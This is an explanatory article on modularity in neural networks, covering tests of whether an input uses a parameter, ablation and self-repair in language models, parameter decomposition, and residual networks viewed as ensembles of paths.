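# Modularity in neural networks: how much of a network each input uses, and whether networks divide into parts

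## Networks, parameters and the argument from sparse use to parts

A neural network is modular if it has parts that do distinct jobs, so that one can remove or study one part with little effect on the jobs of the others. Most neural networks are not designed to be modular. Their designers choose an overall shape and a training procedure, usually gradient descent, which sets the network's millions or billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) through small repeated corrections that lower the error on example data. Experiments are needed to determine whether the trained network divides into parts. One argument that it does starts from the observation that the network's output for any single input seems to depend on only some of the parameters.

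### Weights, layers and transformers

Most parameters are weights. A network holds its input as a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies that list by a weight matrix, a rectangular table of weights, to get a new list. Each row of the matrix gives one number in the new list, the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by the weight in the matching place of the row. For example, a matrix with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) turns the activations (1, 4) into 2·1 − 1·4 = −2 and 0·1 + 3·4 = 12, and the activations (4, 1) into 7 and 3. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each result, and one can treat the biases as an extra column of the matrix.

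Applying several matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so networks apply a nonlinear function in between. A common and simple one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, it turns (−2, 12) into (0, 12) and leaves (7, 3) unchanged. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. The first neuron's activation is zero on the first input, so its two weights contribute nothing to later calculations, but they do matter on the second input. This is a small example of sparse use, in which only a small part of the parameters matters to the output on any one input, and that part differs between inputs.

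In a plain network, each layer replaces the activations it receives. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block of layers that computes F(x) from x passes on x + F(x). Information can therefore bypass the block, and if the block is deleted, x still reaches the next one.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, relies on residual connections throughout. It cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). At each position in the text, the network keeps a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each transformer layer adds to it twice, first from a set of attention heads and then from a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP).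 After the last layer, a matrix converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three separate matrices to get a query, a key and a "value" vector. It compares queries with keys to compute an attention pattern, which gives each position a set of shares, adding up to one, for itself and every earlier position. The head then averages the value vectors according to these shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Textbooks usually describe stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running each head separately, with its own block of the large matrix, and adding the results. Removing a head therefore deletes one term from a sum, although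 later layers then receive a different sum and may compute something different.

The feed-forward layer computes W₂·g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ separately at each position, where g is the nonlinear function and b₁ and b₂ are biases. W₁ maps the vector x to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and W₂ maps the result back to the original width. Each neuron therefore corresponds to one row of W₁ and one column of W₂. Many language models use GELU for g, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its output for negative inputs is small but seldom exactly zero, so it is less clear which neurons count as inactive.

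Some networks are built to use only some of their neurons for each input. A mixture of experts splits a layer into groups of neurons, called experts, and a router (or gating function) selects the few that run. Each expert handles only a subset of the training data and tends to specialise in it, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The harder case is the ordinary "dense" network, where every weight takes part in the arithmetic for every input, so any selection has to come from the values in that arithmetic.

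### Ablation and the parameter vector

Researchers test whether a piece of a network matters by ablating it. They remove the piece, usually by setting it to zero, then run the network again and compare the outputs. Ablating the first row of the example matrix leaves the output for (1, 4) at (0, 12), but changes the output for (4, 1) from (7, 3) to (0, 3). Researchers can also ablate a piece partially, for example by halving a weight, or replace an activation with an average value instead of zero, and these choices can change whether the piece appears to matter.

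All of a network's weights can be written as one list, called the parameter vector. The example matrix becomes (2, −1, 0, 3), a point in four-dimensional space. As a realistic example, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small language model with four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, six heads per layer and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. These layers contain 24 matrices, six per layer, with about 28 million weights in total, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The behaviour of the layers depends on their parameter vector, a point in a space of about 28 million dimensions.

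A list of parameters does not show how to divide it into parts that do different jobs. For example, (2, −1, 0, 3) equals both (2, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 3), which follows the rows of the matrix, and (1, −1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0, 2), which does not.

### Why anyone wants parts

The need to divide networks into parts comes mainly from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper describes reverse engineering in three steps: dividing the object into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing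 those hypotheses. When a test fails, the hypothesis or the division may be wrong.

A person cannot understand a function of 28 million weights all at once, so it has to be explained piece by piece. This works only if each piece can be studied in what *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls "relative isolation". If the explanation of one piece depended on the state of every other piece, a person would still have to understand everything at once.

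The most obvious candidates for a network's parts are the neurons, attention heads and layers that its architecture supplies, but these work poorly as units. Early studies of single neurons were inspired by the neuron doctrine in neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Many artificial neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of feature, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no better. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may extend over more than one layer. These problems may be partly due to superposition, in which a network stores or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap.

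Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron description would be a perfectly accurate account of what the network does. They object that it would be needlessly long and that each of its units would combine several jobs.

Much of the field divides up the activations instead. These methods collect activations over many inputs and look for directions that represent recognisable features. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the parameter papers discussed here, described a weakness of this approach in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. A network's activations for pictures of cats might be sortable by the position in which the cat stands, even if the network treats them all simply as cats. The sorting would then reflect a pattern in the data that plays no role in the computation. Finding out whether the network uses such a pattern requires knowing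 what it computes with, which means examining the parameters.

Braun and colleagues give a more direct reason why it is natural to look for mechanisms in parameter space, which is that gradient descent puts whatever a network learns into its parameter vector. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, repeat the point and add that activation-based methods have not yet provided a canonical way to factor the model itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

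### The argument in four premises

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons spread over several layers, but they contend that one direction in parameter space implements it. Changing the parameters along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact. On all other inputs, ablating the parameters along it should make no difference. In the interview, Sharkey gives a more everyday example of a network that labels pictures, which may use few of the same parts for a cat as for the Eiffel Tower.

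If that holds generally, sparse use offers a way to find parts. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. On any given input, only part of a network's parameters matters to the output.
2. The part that matters differs between inputs, and the same parts recur across many inputs.
3. Parts that recur in this way are separable functional units, each with a job of its own, which one can remove or study with little effect on the other jobs.
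4. One can find these units from the network alone, that is, from its weights and its behaviour on data, without a list of jobs to look for.

The argument appears throughout the papers on parameter decomposition, a family of methods that learn to write the parameter vector as a sum of sparsely used vectors. The fullest statement is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, an April 2026 technical report from a team led by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The report claims to make no strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, but it does assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Otherwise, the report says, networks would not be modular, and "without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units."

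The reasoning in that passage goes from the absence of sparse use to the absence of parts, so it makes sparse use necessary, but not sufficient, for a decomposition into parts. A network could satisfy premise 1 on every input while the selection of weights shifted gradually from one input to the next. If no group of weights reliably appeared together, the network would have no parts. The assumption is also about mechanisms, so it presupposes that they exist, whereas the experiments that could support it are about neurons, heads, blocks and weights.

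The report says only that networks "appear" not to use all their parameters at once when it moves from mechanisms to parameters. It cites three works for this, the same three that Braun and colleagues had cited a year earlier: a 2016 paper by Veit, Wilber and Belongie on residual networks, a 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues on converting feed-forward layers to mixtures of experts, and one by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas on networks built from attention alone. The last paper is about a loss of rank that grows with depth, which is at best indirect evidence about how many parameters a single input needs.

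Bushnaq and colleagues are even more cautious about the move from recurrence to parts (premise 3). They write that if the same subsets of parameters serve many inputs together, they *may* belong to the same mechanism. Their methods then search for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original parameters, with each input needing as few of them as possible. Braun and colleagues think that components with these properties would deserve to be called mechanisms. This makes premise 4 partly a matter of definition, because whatever meets the criteria counts as a unit. Both papers leave open whether mechanisms exist. The earlier one uses the phrase "if such mechanisms exist", and a footnote in the later one says that one would first have to accept, as a philosophical matter, that they exist in networks larger than toy examples.

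The host of The Cognitive Revolution relays an analogy from Sharkey that illustrates the assumption. In the analogy, someone builds a giant mixture of experts and then merges all the experts into a single dense network, and parameter decomposition separates them again. A network trained in the ordinary way never had experts to merge, so the analogy fits only to the extent that training produced something like them anyway.

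Each premise needs different evidence. For premise 1, the evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers delete residual blocks, attention heads or inactive neurons from trained networks and measure the damage. Premise 2 needs experiments that choose what to drop separately for each input, as conversions to mixtures of experts do, because a piece that can be deleted for all inputs at once shows only static redundancy. Premise 3 depends on whether removing a part harms one job and spares the rest, and the main reason to doubt this premise is superposition. Premise 4 depends on results from the decomposition methods themselves, first on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers know in advance, and then on small language models, where they have no known mechanisms to check the results against.

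## What it means for an input to use a parameter

The first premise is that only some of a network's parameters matter to the output on any given input. Whether this is true depends on how one decides that a parameter matters. Researchers use several tests, which can give different answers for the same network and input. In the small network below, one input uses either one or three of the four neurons, depending on the test.

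### Six tests on a network with four neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output

y = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ − 5h₄, where h₁ = h₃ = h₄ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂).

On the input (1, 0), the neurons h₁, h₃ and h₄ equal 1 and h₂ equals 0, so y = 1 + 0 + 5 − 5 = 1.

The simplest test is whether a neuron's activation is non-zero, hᵢ(x) ≠ 0. By this test, the input (1, 0) uses three of the four neurons. The test needs a cut-off in networks with GELU, because few of their activations are exactly zero.

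A second test applies to weights. Suppose a piece of a weight matrix reads one direction v and writes one direction u. It turns the activations a into u multiplied by v·a (the sum of the products of matching entries), so it contributes nothing if v·a = 0. The incoming weights of h₂ read the direction (0, 1), and (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0, so the two tests agree on the input (1, 0). They differ on the input (1, −1), where v·a = −1 but ReLU sets h₂ to zero. A non-zero v·a is only weak evidence of use. Bushnaq and colleagues, who mention both ways a parameter can go unused, warn that superposition makes many pieces interact with the activations without affecting the output, and that other pieces can suppress a strong interaction later on.

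The other four tests are based on the output. We write the parameter vector as a sum of n pieces and multiply piece i by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the piece, 0.5 halves it and 0 ablates it. We write f(x; m) for the output on input x with these multipliers. If the pieces in the example are the four outgoing weights 1, 1, 5 and −5, the output on the input (1, 0) is m₁ + 5m₃ − 5m₄.

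Under the gradient test, an input uses a piece if ∂f/∂mᵢ ≠ 0 when all multipliers equal 1, meaning that a tiny change in the piece changes the output. The four slopes are 1, 0, 5 and −5, so the input again uses h₁, h₃ and h₄. The test takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives an output's slopes for every piece, but changing a piece slightly can have a very different effect from removing it.

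Ablating one piece at a time directly measures the effect of removing it. By this test, piece i matters if setting mᵢ = 0, with all other multipliers at 1, changes f. Removing h₁ changes y from 1 to 0, removing h₂ leaves y at 1, removing h₃ gives −4, and removing h₄ gives 6. Judged by the size of the change, h₃ and h₄ each matter five times as much as h₁.

One can also ablate many pieces at once. A set S of pieces suffices for x if setting the multipliers to 1 in S and 0 elsewhere leaves f(x) unchanged. Keeping only h₁ gives y = 1, so h₁ suffices and the input uses one neuron out of four. The two neurons that looked most important when ablated one at a time are not needed, because their contributions cancel.

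The strictest test requires the output to stay the same for every choice of multipliers outside S, including partial ones. The set {h₁} now fails, since m₃ = 0 with m₄ = 1 gives −4. The smallest set that passes is {h₁, h₃, h₄}.

Whether the input uses h₃ and h₄ depends on the purpose. To compute this output with as little computation as possible, h₁ is enough. For explaining or editing the network, the strict answer is more useful, because removing h₃ for some other reason will change this output too.

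Bushnaq and colleagues give a further argument against relying on joint ablation. One could invent a separate piece for every training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example when it runs alone, and add one leftover piece to make the total correct. Every example would then need only one piece, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the network. Requiring that unused pieces can be ablated in any combination excludes this trick, because the output would have to stay the same with any mixture of the other examples' pieces present. Another advantage of this strict test is that if S₁ suffices for one input and S₂ for another, then S₁ and S₂ together suffice for both.

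Such a strict test is hard to compute exactly. With k pieces outside the set, there are 2ᵏ ways to keep or remove them, before counting partial ablations, and Braun and colleagues consider an exact calculation infeasible. In practice, researchers approximate it, for example with gradients, random combinations or a search for the most damaging ones. The test can also be too strict. Pieces with no real role on an input may still add small amounts of interference, and an adversary who chooses the worst combination may accumulate enough of it to change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness to demand, but they suggest looking at the ablations that people would realistically perform.

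### Two parts that can each do the job

The second example is y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. For nonnegative a and b, a ReLU network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The sum is 2, the cap reduces it to 1, and both parts are active.

Suppose the output for an input is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the contributions of two parts and both equal 1. A small change in a has no effect because the sum stays above the cap, so the gradient is zero. Removing a also leaves the output at 1, since min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The same holds for b. The input therefore uses neither part according to the gradient test and single ablation, even though removing both parts reduces the output to 0.

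Looking for a sufficient set corrects this mistake but does not give a unique answer. Keeping either a or b is enough, whether the other is present, halved or absent. Keeping half of each is also enough. Even the strictest test does not determine which of the two the input uses, so a method that reports a single sufficient set may report a different one on another input or in another training run. The table shows the results for both examples.

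| Test | First example, input (1, 0) | Second example, a = b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation is non-zero | h₁, h₃, h₄ | a, b |
| Activation lies partly along the direction read | h₁, h₃, h₄ | a, b |
| Gradient is non-zero | h₁, h₃, h₄ | neither |
| Ablation alone changes the output | h₁, h₃, h₄ | neither |
| Smallest sufficient set, others ablated together | h₁ | a or b |
| Smallest sufficient set, others ablated in any combination | h₁, h₃, h₄ | a or b |

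### Self-repair in language models

Something like the second example happens in trained language models. When researchers remove one component, later components often change in ways that partly compensate, which is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score, or logit, of the model's preferred next token. Calculating it doesn't require removing anything, because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt and running the rest of the network again. They took the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

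For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of input they may need. Later layers compensated for the loss. After attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the preferred token. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the amount of compensation.

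This model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The earlier guess that self-repair comes from dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues also ask which layer we should call responsible for an answer if one layer produces it in the intact network and another produces it after an ablation. This question has the same form as the choice between a and b.

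The effect might have been a reaction to the drastic damage of removing an entire layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads. For Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, they used a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when they remove it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

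Possibly 30% of this repair came from layer normalisation, which hardly counts as a component. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on when another part of a network fails. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement and measured how the contributions of later units changed. The contributions changed almost linearly, whereas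 a backup that switched on only after a loss would respond little at first and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal, even when nothing had been ablated. On this account, ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens with it, and the result looks like repair.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the cancelling pair h₃ and h₄ would be a better model of self-repair than the spare part b if h₄ took its input from h₃. In the first example, h₄ takes its input from x₁, so removing h₃ doesn't change h₄. If h₄ took its input from h₃ instead, removing h₃ would also set h₄ to zero and leave y at 1. Single ablation would then miss h₃, even though h₃ was active and h₄ was cancelling it.

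In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found opposition of this kind in ordinary runs over about 100,000 tokens of text. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, while GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the contribution had the reverse effect, especially in early layers, where the next layer wrote partly in the missing direction.

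Still, there is limited evidence that standing opposition is the whole explanation. The true-or-false experiment covers one task and one answer token, and its units were chosen because their effect on truth-related words was easy to read. Ahmad and colleagues also put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5%, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. Both figures could be right, because the two experiments differ in task and intervention. For example, swapping a signal for its opposite may shorten the stream less than removing a whole head.

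Self-repair also seems to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a drink, so the recipient must be Mary. They ablated the heads that fetch the right name and split the lost contribution exactly into the part that the rest of the network restored and the part that reached the output. When the loss was 0.5 logits, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters restored slightly more than the full loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

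The responding heads in the large model still reduced the damage. In a second experiment, the ablated heads had directly contributed 0.85 logits, and ablating them did 0.58 logits of damage when the other heads could respond. When Gupta and colleagues froze the main responding heads at their normal outputs, including those that normally suppress the right name, the damage rose to 1.02 logits, more than the ablated heads' direct contribution. These results come from one narrow task, but if the trend holds more widely, ablations understate components' importance in the intact network more in small models than in large ones.

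### Choices that move a reported percentage

A statement such as "each input uses 10% of the network" is incomplete without the test used to decide whether an input uses a parameter. The percentage depends on that test, and also on what replaces the ablated part, how much loss the researchers tolerate and what they count as one input.

The usual replacements for an activation are zero, its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another randomly chosen input (resample ablation). Suppose the first example receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, so that every neuron has an average of 0.5. On (1, 0), replacing h₃ with zero changes y from 1 to −4, but replacing it with its average gives 1 + 2.5 − 5 = −1.5. h₂ is already 0 on this input, so replacing it with zero changes nothing, but its average raises y to 1.5 and its value on the other input raises y to 2. Whether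 h₂ counts as used therefore depends on the replacement. Replacing an activation with zero tests whether the signal matters at all, while using the average or a resampled value removes only the information the signal carries about this particular input.

Zero can also be an unnatural value for a neuron. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value on a statement, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. A replacement value v has position λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the value on the opposite statement minus the normal value. Suppose a neuron equals 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false opposite. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which overshoots the value for the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +2, which strengthens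 the original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 when the neuron's two values are close together.

The replacement activation also affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda took a head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with zero, the final scaling factor shrank on all of these tokens. It shrank on 98.75% of them with the average output and on 90.66% with resampled outputs. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Bushnaq and colleagues ablate parameters instead of activations, which avoids having to choose a replacement activation, although shrinking a piece towards zero is also a choice.

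No large network gives exactly the same output after an ablation, so every test needs a tolerance for how much the output can change. A looser tolerance makes more pieces look unused. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small language model and estimated the importance of each of their learned pieces, between 0 and 1, at every position in a text. The intact model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, is 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0 raises the loss to 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.5 raises it to 3.02. Neither cut-off is the correct one, and each gives a different percentage of pieces used.

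The number of pieces an input uses depends on whether we count per token or across the whole text. If each of ten tokens uses a different 2% of the pieces, the text uses 20%. Bushnaq and colleagues count separately at each position and find an average of 205 pieces. A single prediction can depend on more pieces than that, because attention heads bring in results computed at earlier positions, possibly with other pieces. A count per token therefore gives the lowest figure and is comparable only with other counts per token.

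### Static redundancy and sparse use

Even a careful measurement of how much of a network each input uses cannot show whether different inputs use different parts. Suppose 90% of a network is unused on every input tested. If it is the same 90% each time, one could delete it permanently and the remaining 10% would be enough, which is called static redundancy. If the unused part changes from input to input, this is sparse use. Only sparse use supports the second premise.

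We can distinguish static redundancy from sparse use by comparing two shares of the network's pieces. Let U(x) be the set of pieces that input x uses under some fixed test. The share used on one input is the size of U(x) divided by the total number of pieces, averaged over inputs. The share ever used is the number of pieces that appear in U(x) for at least one input in a large sample, divided by the same total. The network has static redundancy if both shares are small and nearly equal, and sparse use if the first is small and the second is large.

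The first example contains some of each. Under joint ablation, (1, 0) uses only h₁ and (0, 1) uses only h₂, so each input uses 25% of the neurons and 50% are ever used. The other two neurons, h₃ and h₄, cancel on every input, so one could delete the pair permanently. Under ablation in any combination, (1, 0) uses three neurons and (0, 1) uses one. An input then uses 50% of the neurons on average and 100% are ever used, so this test finds no static redundancy. Both shares must therefore come from the same test.

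Bushnaq and colleagues report figures that come close to this comparison. They started with 38,912 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and 9,972 of these were still "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. An average position uses 205 pieces, or 2.1% of the live ones, which indicates sparse use. The live pieces are the right total because the other 28,940 were spare capacity in the method and are not evidence of redundancy in the network. However, these are learned pieces, and training rewarded them for being needed rarely, so the 2.1% does not apply to neurons, heads or individual weights.

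The sample also has to be large. If one token in 100,000 needs a piece, a sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of including no such token, and someone might delete the piece as redundant. With a million tokens, that chance is below 0.01%.

Interchangeable parts can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose that a and b in the second example both equal 1 on every input, and that a method picks one of them at random each time. The share used on one input is 50% and the share ever used is 100%, which looks like sparse use, although one could delete b permanently without increasing the loss. To detect this, researchers can keep one fixed selection of the same size for all inputs and compare its loss with the loss of the per-input selections. If the fixed selection does equally well, the variation between inputs was arbitrary.

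## Removing blocks from residual networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) is the oldest of the three works that the parameter decomposition papers cite for sparse use. Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from residual networks trained to classify images and found that deleting a single block usually made almost no difference to accuracy. They explained this by treating a residual network as a large collection of paths from input to output.

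### Counting the paths

Let y₀ be the activations that enter the first block, and f₁ the function that the block computes. With its residual connection, the block passes on y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀). The second block does the same with y₁:

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

Information from y₀ can reach y₂ by four routes: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. A third block gives

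y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

Each of the four paths can now go through the third block or around it, which makes eight paths. Every further block doubles the number, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes only the paths that go through it, which are exactly half of the total. A plain network has only one path, which goes through every layer in turn, so deleting any layer breaks that path.

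The paths through the network correspond to separate terms in a sum only if the blocks are linear. If two blocks compute f₁(y) = ay and f₂(y) = by, the output is (1 + a)(1 + b)y₀ = y₀ + ay₀ + by₀ + aby₀, with one term per path. If f₂ is instead ReLU, with y₀ = 1 and f₁(y₀) = −3, the second block receives 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. If the two paths into that block were independent, they would contribute ReLU(1) + ReLU(−3) = 1. In a real network, one path's contribution can therefore depend on the others, and only an experiment can show how much.

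### Deleting and shuffling trained blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. They did not switch off any layers during training, so neither network was trained to work with layers missing.

Deleting any one layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, an error of about 90%. In the residual network, most single deletions had no noticeable effect, but deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image raised the error modestly. A residual network with 66 blocks, trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, gave similar results.

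Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, reaching about 20% with ten blocks gone, compared with about 6% for a full network of this size. With twenty blocks gone, performance dropped severely. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or one in 1,024, though they mistakenly put the fraction at roughly one in a million.

Such a smooth decline is typical of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, because its predictions get gradually worse as models are removed. Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks of the same size, which put some late blocks before early ones and created paths that never existed in training. The error again rose only gradually with the amount of shuffling.

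A path's length is the number of blocks it goes through. There are C(54, k) paths of length k, one for each way to choose k of the 54 blocks. The lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution with mean 27, and more than 95% of the paths have lengths from 19 to 35.

Much shorter paths dominate training, however. Veit and colleagues measured this by running images forward through the whole trained network, then calculating the gradient backwards through only k randomly chosen blocks, bypassing the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. When they multiplied its typical size by the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Each block has two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep, and they make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new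 network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch of images, so the average path was 11.5 blocks long. Its error was 5.96%, which was not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training.

If short paths do most of the work, it is less surprising that the network survives a few deletions. The share of paths of length x that survive d deletions is C(54 − d, x)/C(54, x), which falls much faster for long paths:

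| Blocks deleted | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 17 | Length 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | below 0.000001% |

The network could depend entirely on short paths and still need all of its weights for every image, because the 54 paths that each go through only one block together use every block. The 0.45% figure therefore does not show that 0.45% of the network's parameters are enough.

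### Many shallow networks or one improving estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that the ensemble reading doesn't explain why a block can still work when the block before it is deleted. If each block turned its input into a new kind of representation, the deletion would give the next block the wrong kind of input. They propose that the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks between two changes of resolution) all estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the others refine it.

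More precisely, feature i has a final value Aᵢ for each image, and the error of its estimate after block k, aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ, should average zero. Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. In the last stage, the estimates were too low. The narrowing is weaker evidence than the near-zero average error, since the estimate would tend to approach its final value anyway as fewer additions remain.

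The two readings differ on whether a block's position matters. Every block lies on the same number of paths of each length, so if only the number of surviving short paths counts, deleting any one block should do the same damage. If blocks refine an estimate, deleting one should usually do little harm, but deleting the block that makes the first estimate, or one that starts a new stage, should do more. Greff and colleagues note that deleting early blocks, or blocks that change resolution, did more damage. Shuffling blocks is less informative, because both readings predict a gradual decline and because Veit and colleagues could swap only blocks of matching size.

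Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason to expect refinement. If a block changes its input h by a small amount F(h), the loss L changes by approximately F(h)·∂L/∂h. Training lowers the loss, so it favours blocks that make this product negative, which means that F(h) points partly against the gradient. In the networks they trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of every block, and most clearly of the late ones.

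Some blocks do more than refine the representation. In a network with ten blocks and no change of resolution, the first few changed the activations by up to twice their original size. Deleting the first block ruined the network's performance, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build a representation and late blocks improve it, but they allow that the ensemble interpretation may also be partly right.

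Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) replaced depth with width in *Multi-Residual Networks* to support the ensemble reading. Their 14-layer network adds the outputs of ten parallel functions in each block and has about 1.7 million parameters, as many as a 110-layer residual network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the deep network. Depth still mattered below some threshold. With 0.29 million parameters, an 8-layer network of this kind had an error of 9.28%, while an ordinary 24-layer one had 7.75%. These results show that a network can reach the same accuracy without great depth, but a wide network may reach it by a different computation.

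For modularity, which of these readings is correct matters more than the deletion results. Paths that do not depend much on each other might be candidates for separate parts. A block that makes a small correction to an estimate it shares with its neighbours is also easy to remove, but it has no separate function.

### Paths through attention layers

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) counts paths through attention heads instead of blocks. At each layer, a path can go through one of the H heads or skip them all, so a network with L layers has (H + 1)ᴸ paths, of which C(L, l)·Hˡ have length l. A network with six layers of two heads has 729 paths, including 1 of length zero, 12 of length one and 64 that pass through a head in every layer.

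Without feed-forward layers, the output is exactly a sum with one term per path, apart from a constant. Each term has the form P·X·W, where X holds the input vectors, one row per position. P is a product of attention patterns, which depend on the input, and W is a product of fixed weight matrices. The paths are still not independent, because each head's attention pattern depends on the outputs of earlier heads.

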